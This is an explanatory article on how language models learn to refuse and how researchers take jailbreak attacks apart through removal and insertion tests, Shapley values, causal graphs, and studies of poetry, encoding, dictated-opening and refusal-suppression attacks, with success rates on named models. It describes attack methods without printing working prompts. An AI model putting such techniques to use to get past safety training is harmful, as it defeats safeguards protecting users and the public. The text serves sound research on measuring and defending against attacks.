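# Taking attacks apart to find what a language model's refusals depend on

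## How do models learn to refuse, and why do attacks succeed?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud, weapons or break-ins. After this safety training, a model refuses most such requests when a user makes them plainly, but it still answers some reworded versions. A prompt or manipulation that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse is called an attack or, colloquially, a jailbreak.

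Attacks have circulated since the first release of ChatGPT, and developers have since made them harder to carry out. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests on its own jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal rates don't show why a model refuses, so researchers take attacks apart, change prompts one feature at a time, and alter the numbers inside a model while it runs.

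### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model is first trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The resulting base model has learned languages, facts and writing styles, but it continues an instruction as it would any other text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, adds that base models indiscriminately reproduce the patterns in their training text, including misinformation and abuse.

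Base models rarely refuse harmful instructions. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 such instructions to Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. The base version produced harmful outputs 68.6% of the time, and the chat version produced none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%.

A base model usually becomes a chat model through two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions paired with good answers and train it to make those answers more probable. For a harmful instruction, the good answer is a refusal. The second stage, preference training, uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which scores the language model's answers, and then trains the language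 model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), preference pairs teach a model which categories of request to refuse, but it matters who wrote the example refusals. The report's model assigned low probability to refusals written by people, and training it to prefer them raised its refusal rate and made it lose other skills. Training on refusals the model had generated itself had neither effect.

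Models learn to refuse from examples, not from an explicit rule such as "refuse if harmful". Any pattern that separates the refused examples from the answered ones can become the basis of refusal, whether or not that pattern is harm. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across many languages, found that base models refused almost nothing and their instruction-tuned versions refused reliably, but the tuning also made the models refuse more harmless prompts.

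### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes a message, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It also wraps the message in a chat template, a fixed set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's answer should begin. The template's closing tokens come after the whole request and just before the first word of the answer, so *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) focuses on activations at these tokens.

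Each token enters the model as a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every token using information from earlier tokens. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The pick usually involves chance, so the model can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time.

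One can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space might lead from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. Researchers can measure how far an activation lies along a direction, and they can move it further along or erase its component in that direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations alone. A probe's success shows that the activations contain this information, but does not show that the model uses it. Monitoring only requires the information to be present. For example, OpenAI added classifiers on activations to its GPT-5.6 safeguards to detect cyber abuse.

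The word "ablation" has two uses in this field. In an attack ablation, a researcher removes or replaces part of a successful attack without changing the model. In a model ablation, the researcher keeps the prompt the same and removes part of the model's internal machinery or signal. The most common kind of model ablation in work on refusal is directional ablation, which erases the component of an activation along one direction.

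Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, a survey with experiments, did both on Llama-2-7B. They took attack prompts that an automated search had produced, all of them successful, and replaced one token at a time with blank filler. The success rate fell from 100% to 26.6%. They also gave the model plain harmful requests and cut out runs of consecutive layers, and the rate rose from 0% to 92.8%. So the sign of the result depends on what the researcher took away: a drop means that part of the attack mattered, a rise means that part of the model did. (Both figures are generous, since Zhao and colleagues counted a prompt as changed if any one of the many removals they tried had an effect.)

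### Counting successful attacks and mistaken refusals

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack, as scored by a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. Researchers also need the rate without any attack, which Qi and colleagues call the harmfulness rate, because some models answer some harmful requests when asked directly.

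The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate usually counts goals met, not attacks that worked. If an attacker gets several tries at each request and needs only one success, the rate rises with the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

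In one published comparison, one method had 392 tries per request and its rival had one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these rates can't be used to judge which method is better. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to the chat version of Llama-2-7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the output very random. The model answered 83% of them at least once. By their own reading, many of the requests were not really harmful, so the 83% figure is better evidence of the effect of asking again than of danger.

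The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0% when the judge only checked that the output contained no stock refusal phrase, and 2.7% when a language model graded whether the output was a specific and convincing answer. Much of the gap arose because the model often just translated the request back into English, as it did in 31 of the 50 outputs examined.

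Judges can also err differently on different models. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each answer half of the harmful requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each model. Its mistakes are more often false alarms on one model and missed successes on the other, so the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%. A difference between two such rates therefore means little unless the requests, the number of tries and the quality of the judging are comparable.

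A model could reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal as the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses. The refused prompts are often ones that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

When a model gets better at refusing harmful requests, it can also start refusing more harmless ones. Anthropic reported in 2026 that on cyber-related coding tests, its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more harmless requests. This trade-off is more severe in some areas than others. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless prompts about its general usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

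### Two explanations from 2023

Later work on why attacks succeed tends to start from *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). They studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since replaced, so their numbers are out of date, but their two explanations are still in use.

One explanation for why attacks succeed is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict so that following instructions outweighs safety. In a harmless case, a developer might train an assistant to end every answer about wild mushrooms with advice to consult an expert. A user then gives it a description of a mushroom and asks for the name in one word. The assistant cannot both obey the length limit and give the advice, so its response depends on which training is stronger. Real attacks of this type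 dictate how the answer must open, or forbid phrases that refusals normally contain.

The other explanation is mismatched generalization. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does, so the model can understand some kinds of requests that it never learned to refuse. If every mushroom example in the developer's training set was in English, the same assistant may understand a question in Welsh and answer it without the advice.

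Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests converted into a text encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its outputs were unclear because it could not follow encoded instructions. The more capable model was more vulnerable here, as mismatched generalization would predict, so better models are not always safer.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods, including control versions that weakened the feature thought to make an attack work, and these did worse. For each of the 32 requests, drawn from the developers' own safety testing, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3. Counting a success when any of many attempts works inflates this result. Claude v1.3 appears to have been trained specifically against harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack, but other types of attack still worked. Wei and colleagues concluded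 that training against particular attacks was not enough, and that larger models would not solve the problem on their own. They argued that the conflict between objectives comes from the training objective itself, which rewards safe behaviour but also penalises drifting too far from the base model.

Wei and colleagues used their explanations to devise new attacks that worked, which is better evidence than only explaining old ones. But they could not look inside the models, and they described their confirmation as indirect. The labels also overlap. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a harmful request phrased as an educational question as an example of competing objectives, but it could equally be an example of wording that safety training had missed. Neither label identifies which feature of the prompt made an attack succeed. Two years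 after Wei and colleagues' work, the same taxonomy still described the specific reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood".

### Two senses of shallow safety training

Later researchers have often put the weakness down to shallow safety training, an expression with two meanings.

Qi and colleagues call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which is where they found the largest differences between chat models and their base versions. They trace the problem to the training examples. People who write example answers do not naturally write one that begins by helping with a crime and then breaks off to refuse. A model that learns to refuse in its opening words also almost never reaches a harmful passage during reinforcement learning, so it has little chance to learn to stop partway through one. If an attack gets the model past the opening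 without a refusal, little prevents it from completing the harmful answer.

Safety training is shallow in another sense if it ties refusal to surface cues, such as particular words or sentence patterns, rather than to harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training request for help making a fake testimonial video. Most of the request is harmless, including the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video", but training a model to refuse it can tie refusal to those phrases as well as to the deception.

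To test this, they had a language model strip the harmful part from a set of training requests. They then gave safety training to a version of Llama-3 that hardly refused anything. Its refusal rate on the stripped, harmless requests rose from 3.6% to 71.4%, even though ordinary harmless examples carried four fifths of the weight in training. The model refused looser paraphrases of the stripped requests less often, with rates as low as 45.4%. Because this was a small model with a narrow training set, the percentages can't be assumed to hold for commercial assistants, but they do show the mechanism at work.

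*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points to formulaic openings in the training answers as another source of the same problem. These openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even when they contain no explicit refusal.

A model can have either weakness without the other. It might recognise harm by its meaning but block only the opening words of a harmful response, so attacks that control the opening should work. Or it might refuse throughout its response, but only because the request contains the word "bomb". Harmful requests that avoid the word should then get through, and harmless requests that use it should be refused. We need an experiment to find out which weakness a given model has.

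### The reasoning behind diagnosis

The basic experiment compares a prompt with a counterfactual prompt, a copy in which only one feature has been changed. If the model refuses one but not the other, and the request is equally harmful in both, then refusal depended on that feature.

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmful prompts that eight models had answered and added a single alarming word with no bearing on the request. The refusal rate rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. The added word did not make the requests more harmful, so the extra refusals must have come from the word itself.

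The inference holds only if the harm stays the same, and it may not if the rewording also makes the request vaguer. Because the output varies by chance, one flip is weak evidence, so Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers to each prompt. After a positive result, other features may still matter too. A negative result is even weaker evidence. If a prompt contains two alarming words and either one is enough to trigger refusal, removing just one will change nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

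## How is an attack taken apart?

Whole attacks are harder to test than pairs of alarming words because many run to several paragraphs and combine a character for the model to play, a scene, rules for the answer and the harmful request itself. Researchers divide such an attack into parts to find out what it depends on. They remove each part from attacks that succeed, add each part to plain requests that the model refuses, and then test the parts in combination.

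### Dividing, removing and adding

The researcher first has to decide what counts as a part. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, went through a collection of attack templates sentence by sentence with security specialists and settled on eight types of part, such as scene-setting, descriptions of a character and bans on certain wording in the answer. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, divided role-play attacks into three parts: a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and format. The choice of parts limits what an experiment can show. Chowdhury and colleagues included the quotation marks around the request in the scenario part, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the story from the effect of the punctuation.

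Removing a part of a successful attack tests whether that part is necessary. If the attack then fails, it depended on the part. Adding the part to a plain request tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that it can overturn a refusal without the rest of the attack. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, draw the same distinction for experiments inside models, where researchers break or restore components instead of removing or adding sentences. They stress that neither result implies the other. Because a model's answers vary, both properties are matters of degree, and researchers measure them by how many percentage points the attack success rate falls or rises.

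Deleting a part is the simplest edit, but Feng and colleagues point out that it can lose information or leave the prompt incoherent, which tends to weaken an attack no matter which part is deleted. They therefore added two other edits, rephrasing the part while keeping its meaning and replacing it with a different type of part. In their case study on GPT-3.5, a specialist took a role-play template that worked well and found that deleting or replacing the character description weakened the attack far more than editing anything else. Because only one person looked at a handful of templates, the case study is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence for a general claim about characters.

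An attack can be taken apart one token at a time. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each token in turn, at least one replacement broke most attacks built by automated search, but 64% to 72% of attacks in fluent prose survived every replacement. Averaged over the attacks containing it, the most influential token in the search-built attacks changed the outcome almost 70% of the time, while no token in the fluent attacks exceeded 15%. They conclude that fluent attacks spread their effect over the whole prompt. Replacing one token at a time can't show whether each token contributes a little or whether several have the same effect.

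### Parts that need each other and parts that can replace each other

Using only removal or only insertion can badly mislead a researcher, as two invented examples show. Each example is an attack with two parts, A and B, and the table gives its success rate with neither part, one part, and both.

| Invented attack | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint attack | 5% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
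| Redundant attack | 5% | 60% | 60% | 62% |

In the joint attack, removing either part lowers the rate from 60% to 10%. Someone who ran only removals might credit each part with 50 points, or 100 in all, although the whole attack raises the rate by just 55 points, from 5% to 60%. Inserting either part alone adds 5 points, so someone who ran only insertions might conclude that neither part matters much.

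The redundant attack shows the opposite pattern. Removing either part lowers the rate by only 2 points, so both look useless, even though either part alone raises it by 55 points. If a researcher removes both together, the rate falls sharply.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe these patterns as AND and OR gates. When a behaviour needs both A and B, breaking either one reveals its importance, but restoring one at a time reveals nothing. When either A or B is enough, restoring one reveals its importance, but breaking one at a time reveals nothing. Real cases are usually less clear-cut. They cite work on backup components in language models, which take over when researchers disable the main component but recover only about 70% of the lost effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) adds that a researcher with only one of the two tests would probably report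 such redundancy as an anomaly.

Searches that discard parts as they go are especially risky. Suppose a researcher deletes A from the redundant attack, sees almost no change, and leaves it out for good. Deleting B then makes the attack fail, so B looks like the only part that matters. If the researcher had started with B, A would have looked like the only one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the reverse case inside models, where a greedy search that restores one component at a time finds only one member of an AND pair.

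A simple sum distinguishes the two cases. Write *v*(A) for the success rate with only A present, *v*(AB) for the rate with both, and *v*(∅) for the rate with neither. The interaction is

*v*(AB) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(∅).

The interaction is zero when the combined effect of the parts equals the sum of their separate effects. It is 60 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 45 points for the joint attack and 62 − 60 − 60 + 5 = −53 points for the redundant attack. A positive interaction means that the combined effect is larger than that sum, and a negative one means that the parts' effects overlap.

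### Sharing out the credit

Researchers sometimes want a single number for each part, and the usual choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Imagine building the attack by adding its parts in some order and writing down how much the success rate changes when a given part arrives. The part's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. For an attack whose set of parts is *N*, with *n* parts in all, the value of part *i* is

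φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other parts, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before part *i*.

Two parts can be added in only two orders, so each part's value is the average of its gain when it is added first and its gain when it is added second. In the joint attack this is (5 + 50) / 2 = 27.5 points per part, and in the redundant attack it is (55 + 2) / 2 = 28.5. The values always add up to the whole attack's gain over the plain request, which is 55 points for the joint attack and 57 for the redundant one, so no gain is counted twice.

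The Shapley values for the two attacks are almost the same, 27.5 and 28.5, even though the attacks work in opposite ways. A defence that neutralised part A would nearly stop the joint attack but barely affect the redundant one. The Shapley value divides credit fairly between the parts but doesn't show how they combine, so it should accompany the full set of success rates, not replace it.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of their three role-play parts on 457 harmful requests, using four versions of the attack and three small open models. On average, the models answered 13.9% of the plain requests and 80.2% of the requests with the full attack. The table compares the results of insertion and removal with the Shapley values calculated from the eight rates, all in percentage points.

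| Part | Gain when added to the plain request | Loss when removed from the full attack | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 3.7 | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| Scenario | 5.4 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| Closing instructions | 12.5 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Total | 21.6 | 73.4 | 66.3 |

The parts work mostly in combination. Added individually, they account for less than a third of the attack's 66.3-point effect. The persona, for example, has almost no effect on its own, but adding it to a prompt that already has the scenario raises the success rate by 31.2 points. Testing personas only on bare requests would have made them look unimportant. However, these figures are averages over models and versions of the attack, so they can hide a model on which two parts are redundant.

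Testing every combination takes 8 prompts per request for an attack with three parts and 1,024 for one with ten, so for longer attacks researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. The values also depend on the outcome the researcher measures. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) treats whole attacks as the parts and examines how much each one contributes to making a model safer. The attacks with the highest success rates did not necessarily contribute the most.

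### What else changed when the part came out?

Deleting a paragraph shortens the prompt, moves the request to a different position and may leave a sentence that refers to the deleted text. Any of these changes could alter the model's answer, so deletion alone doesn't show that the paragraph's content mattered.

One control replaces the deleted part with neutral text of the same length. If the attack fails after the deletion but works when two hundred words about gardening fill the gap, it probably depends on length or position. Special padding tokens also preserve the length, but they are not ordinary text, and a model may react to them differently than it would to a dull paragraph.

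Another control reverses an instruction. "Answer in one word" becomes "don't limit the answer to one word", which keeps most of the vocabulary and the form of a command. If the attack works equally well either way, its success didn't depend on what the instruction meant. It is useful to test a rewording with the same meaning as well, because models can be sensitive to phrasing alone. Chowdhury and colleagues compared instructions to act out an activity with instructions to analyse it by copying internal signals from one prompt to the other. The copying changed the success rate, but so did copying between two wordings of the instruction to analyse, so they concluded that they had not isolated the difference between acting out and analysing.

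Like length and vocabulary, the system message can differ between the prompts being compared. In Chowdhury and colleagues' first comparison of plain and role-play prompts, the plain ones came with a standard system message and the role-play ones didn't, except on a model whose template has no place for one, so those results measure two changes at once. The eight-way experiment kept the system message the same, which makes it better evidence about the effect of each part. Some features, such as the verse form in attacks written as poems, can't be deleted, so a researcher has to rewrite the whole prompt and show that it still makes the same request.

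That last requirement applies to every edit. When an edited attack stops working, the model may have recognised the harm and refused, or it may have misunderstood the request. Researchers can check by asking the model to restate the request, or by applying the same edit to a matched harmless request and seeing whether the model still gives a useful answer. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful request, keeping the topic and format but removing the harmful aim.

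In one version of the attack, with the scenario and closing instructions in place, an automatic judge rated only 14.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to harmless requests as useful. It rated 57.4% as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and 31.4% as harmful. The judge may have wrongly rated some answers as irrelevant, because it was given the request without the role-play that dictated their format. Even so, some of the harmful content probably came from the role-play text rather than the request. In an experiment with only harmful requests, all of it would have looked like a failure to refuse.

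It also helps to count refusals and harmful answers separately. The three models in the eight-way experiment refused 23.6% of harmful requests with the persona and scenario, and 23.7% with the scenario and closing instructions. But the attack success rate was only 50.5% with the persona and scenario, compared with 65.8% for the other prompt, because many of the answers were neither refusals nor of any real use to someone with a harmful aim.

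### Chance and faulty judges

Because a model's answers are partly random, the same attack prompt can get very different answers from it. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten answers to each of 10,329 attack prompts from each of 20 open models. A judge scored every answer from 0, for a refusal or an irrelevant reply, to 1, for full and harmful help. For most prompts the ten scores were identical. But for about a quarter, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75, and for nearly one in five they ranged from 0 to 1.

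Comparing single answers is unreliable for prompts like these, and starting from attacks that succeed makes the comparison even less reliable. Suppose an attack works 60% of the time on each request, and the researcher keeps only the requests on which it worked on a single try. Rerunning the unchanged prompts will succeed only about 60% of the time. If the researcher had deleted part of the attack before the rerun, a careless reader would attribute the 40-point drop to the deletion. To avoid this error, the researcher can rerun the unedited attack alongside the edited ones and compare their success rates.

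The number of answers needed depends on the size of the effect. A success rate *p* estimated from *n* independent answers has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 50-point loss in the joint attack would be obvious from a few dozen answers. To distinguish the redundant attack's 62% from 60% by two standard errors of the difference, a researcher would need nearly 4,800 answers to each version. Ten answers to one request also provide less information about harmful requests in general than single answers to ten different requests.

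Researchers can avoid random variation by making the model always choose the most probable token, as Chowdhury and colleagues did. The same prompt then gives the same answer, but that answer may differ from what users typically get at the model's normal setting.

How researchers combine repeated answers also matters. Angell and colleagues measure an attack's strength by the average of its ten scores and its success by the highest. The highest score is reasonable for someone worried about a persistent attacker, but it is a poor measure for taking attacks apart because it can hide a loss that the average would show. For example, if removing a part lowers the chance of success on each try from 60% to 30%, the chance of at least one success in ten tries only falls from 99.99% to 97%.

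Judges also introduce errors. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time about both harmful and harmless answers. If the true success rate is *r*, the measured rate is 0.2 + 0.6*r*, so a real difference of 50 points shows up as 30. This error is tolerable because the effect shrinks but keeps its sign. It is more serious if an edit changes how the judge behaves. For example, removing an instruction about format might make the answers easier to grade, which could change the measured success rate even if the model's willingness to help stayed the same.

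Measures based on the opening of an answer are particularly unreliable here. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures refusal from the first token, reports attacks where the harmful answer starts with the same word as an ordinary refusal. One of these attacks had instructed the model to start with that word.

Without a perfect judge, a researcher can still work out how many of the judge's labels would have to be wrong to erase a result. Chowdhury and colleagues did this for their edits to the model's internal signals, which they tested on 258 requests, each labelled once before the edit and once after. The largest difference, 56.2 points, would vanish only if 145 of the 516 labels were wrong in the direction that inflated it. The smallest, 1.2 points, would vanish with three such errors. They had no representative human check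 of the labels, so the judge's actual error rate is unknown, but a difference that three errors could erase is weak evidence.

### Can recorded attempts replace experiments?

Large collections of attack attempts already exist, and analysing them would take much less computation than running thousands of new prompts. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of analysis in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, using a system they call Causal Analyst. They combined 100 attack templates with 50 harmful requests and sent the results to seven models, for a total of 35,000 attempts. They labelled each attempt with 37 readable features, such as the number of steps in the task or the presence of a character with good qualities, and sorted the models' answers into five kinds. They then used an algorithm to learn a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one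 variable to another means that the first influences the second.

Roughly, such algorithms look for associations that remain after accounting for the other recorded variables. Different algorithms make different assumptions about the data, and Pan and colleagues got graphs with 174, 213 and 381 arrows from the same attempts. Their own method produced the graph with 213, and they argue that it strikes the best balance between missing real links and including false ones. The number of arrows alone can't establish that, because nobody knows the true graph.

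The researchers' assumptions also shaped the graphs. Pan and colleagues allowed only 628 of the 1,764 possible arrows. Some exclusions are safe; for example, an answer can't influence the prompt that came before it. Others are debatable, such as the rule that features of one attack family, like encoding the text, never influence features of another, like setting a scene.

As a check, Pan and colleagues shuffled the data to break the link between prompt features and the models' answers. Their method then found 78 arrows instead of 213, so the original graph reflects patterns in the data. But shuffling destroys misleading associations along with causal ones, so the test can't show which arrows are causal.

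Suppose people who write kindly characters into their templates also tend to dictate how the answer should open, and only the dictated opening makes the attack work. Templates with kindly characters will succeed more often in the records. If nobody recorded the opening as a feature, an algorithm may well draw an arrow from the character to success, even though deleting the character would change nothing. Statisticians distinguish *P*(success | character), the success rate among prompts that happen to contain the character, from *P*(success | do(character)), the rate after a researcher inserts the character and leaves everything else alone. Removal and insertion tests estimate the second rate directly, while estimating it from records requires assuming that they contain every common cause that matters.

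The 35,000 attempts are also less varied than they seem, because they use only 100 templates, each repeated across 50 requests and seven models. Many of the features describe the template. If two of these features nearly always occur together in the 100 templates, repeating the templates won't separate their effects.

A list of causes also doesn't show whether each one makes the outcome more or less likely. Four of the five direct causes that Pan and colleagues list most prominently for harmful answers also appear in the corresponding list for refusals, including the character with good qualities. A feature might help attacks on one model and make another more likely to refuse, or help in one combination and hurt in another. A causal arrow that doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative is compatible with all of these possibilities.

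A graph can still be a good way to choose what to test. Trying every combination of 37 yes-or-no features would take about 137 billion prompts per request, so researchers need a shortlist. Pan and colleagues went on to rewrite prompts to strengthen features that the graph had picked out, and compared them with prompts padded to about the same length. On a Qwen model, the rewrites raised the success rate from 23.7% to 28.0%, while two kinds of padding gave 23.8% and 24.7%. On Llama-3, the rewrites raised it from 14.3% to 15.1%, and padding lowered it slightly. Length alone doesn't explain the gain on Qwen, though a rewrite can easily change more than the feature it was meant to strengthen. The gain on Llama-3 is so small that researchers would need many repeated answers before relying on it.

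## Which parts of real attacks matter?

Attacks written as poems are hard to ablate because rhyme, rhythm, imagery, word order and vocabulary all change together. They are worth studying because they work well.

### Poems against plain requests

An earlier study found that rewriting harmful requests as poetry made them up to eighteen times more likely to succeed, and suggested that condensed metaphor, rhythm and unusual narrative framing might be responsible. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested that idea on Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. The researchers used 1,197 harmful prose requests from a public safety benchmark and had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, write 1,200 poems with the same aims. Three language models judged the answers, and people checked the judgements. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe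 answers to 10.44% of the prose requests and 46.92% of the poems.

The two sets differ in more than verse. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long, and DeepSeek-R1 was also instructed to disguise the request, ask for practical guidance and specify that the answer should not rhyme. Some of the 36-point gap could therefore come from length or from a more insistent demand.

To find out which features of the poems mattered, Sorokoletova and colleagues sorted poetic devices into three levels, following the literary theorist Yury Lotman.

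| Level | Devices |
|---|---|
| Language and sound | Alliteration and other sound patterns; archaic, technical or colloquial words; inverted word order, run-on lines, pauses within a line |
| Form | Rhyme scheme, metre, stanza |
| Meaning | Imagery and figurative language |

They tested each device on 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, removing it from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and adding it to prose that the model had handled safely. They started with single devices, then tried whole groups, and then combinations such as rhyme with sentence structure.

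No device made much difference by itself. Removing the rhyme scheme from 30 successful poems led to 5 refusals, and adding rhyme to 30 refused prose prompts led to 7 unsafe answers. The average rate of change across all devices was about 16% in each direction. Sorokoletova and colleagues concluded that no single device is necessary or sufficient.

In all seven cases where rhyming a request overturned a refusal, the cause was the loss of the blunt words that typically trigger refusal, not the rhyme itself. A line that has to rhyme with "night" can't end in "explosive", so a milder word takes its place.

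They then tested vocabulary alone. In one version, they moved the harmful terms from the prose into the poems. In the other, they swapped in moderately neutral terms. Only moving the harmful terms changed whether the answers were safe.

They also removed poetic features from one poem step by step. The poem still worked as an attack after losing several metrical devices, and the model refused only when almost nothing poetic remained. Adding or cutting figurative language in the same poem made no difference.

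### How much can thirty pairs show?

Five changes in 30 poems is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 34%. For seven in 30, the interval is about 12% to 41%. Rhyme could be a minor influence, or it could decide the outcome for a third of poems. These results rule out that most of these attacks need rhyme, but the test is far too small to rank rhyme against metre or metaphor.

A bigger worry is that the average switch rate was the same in both directions, and the rate for rhyme was close to it. A model on the border between refusing and answering might switch after any edit. The experiment started with poems that had worked and prose that had failed, so every switch counted as an effect of the device. Rewording each poem while keeping all of its devices would be a useful control. If that also switched about one answer in six, the devices would not explain the switches.

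Sorokoletova and colleagues propose that stylistic irregularities add up and that milder words avoid the triggers learned in safety training. The first idea fits the weak results for single devices. If an attack needs any four of eight devices, removing one from a poem that has all eight has no effect, and neither does adding one to plain prose. But the results would look the same if only vocabulary mattered. When the researchers removed devices from a poem step by step, its wording also became plainer, so that test doesn't show which change made the difference.

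The vocabulary test is better evidence, but Sorokoletova and colleagues give no counts for it, so it is unclear how much of the 36-point gap vocabulary explains. Testing four versions of each request, in verse and in prose with either blunt or mild vocabulary, would help separate the effects of form and vocabulary. The separation would still be imperfect because, as they acknowledge, replacing a rhyme also alters sound, rhythm, sentence structure and word choice.

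### What the attention probes could read

Sorokoletova and colleagues also measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight each layer of the model gives to every earlier token. They recorded these weights while Qwen3-14B wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer, and condensed them into 72 numbers per prompt. Each number covers one of three stages of the answer, one of four groups of layers and one of six kinds of prompt token, such as figurative language, the harmful request itself or punctuation.

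A probe trained on these numbers could tell poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Probes trained to tell safe outcomes from unsafe ones reached only 67.3% on prose and 65.8% on poems, compared with about 50% and 53% for guessing. More flexible classifiers did no better. Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model detects poetic form, but that this is largely separate from its detection of harm.

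Neither number fully supports that reading. The poems were easy to tell from the prose because they were three times as long and full of line breaks. The researchers counted line breaks as punctuation, which gave the probe its strongest cues. The probe's high accuracy may therefore reflect layout rather than any recognition of poetry.

The low accuracy on safety is also hard to interpret. By the fiftieth token, a refusal and a harmful answer are usually quite different texts, so a measurement that barely separates them must have lost a lot of information in the averaging. Sorokoletova and colleagues note that the relevant signal may be in other parts of the network, which they did not examine.

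### Control versions from 2023

Control versions are easier to write for short instructions than for poems. Wei and colleagues used their 32 harmful requests to test control versions of several attacks. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered.

| Version | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Dictated opening | 22% | 0% |
| Control: the opening is a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
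| Rules against typical refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded request and encoded answer | 34% | 38% |
| Control: only the request encoded | 9% | 0% |
| Control: only the answer encoded | 6% | 3% |

Dictating the reply's opening and setting rules about its wording both worked because of what the instructions asked for. Neither did much when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting or the rules were inverted. On GPT-4, inverting the rules cut the number of successful requests from eight to none, while using a neutral greeting cut it from seven to two, so the evidence is firmer for the rules. The dictated opening never worked on Claude v1.3, so comparing it with a neutral greeting isn't informative for that model.

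The encoding attack is a real attack whose parts depend on each other. On GPT-4, encoding both the request and the answer gained 22 points more than the separate effects would predict, and on Claude v1.3 the excess was 34 points. A lack of safety training on encoded requests would not explain why encoding the answer matters so much. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model's refusal also depends on what it has written so far.

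### One persona prompt, and what "persona" means

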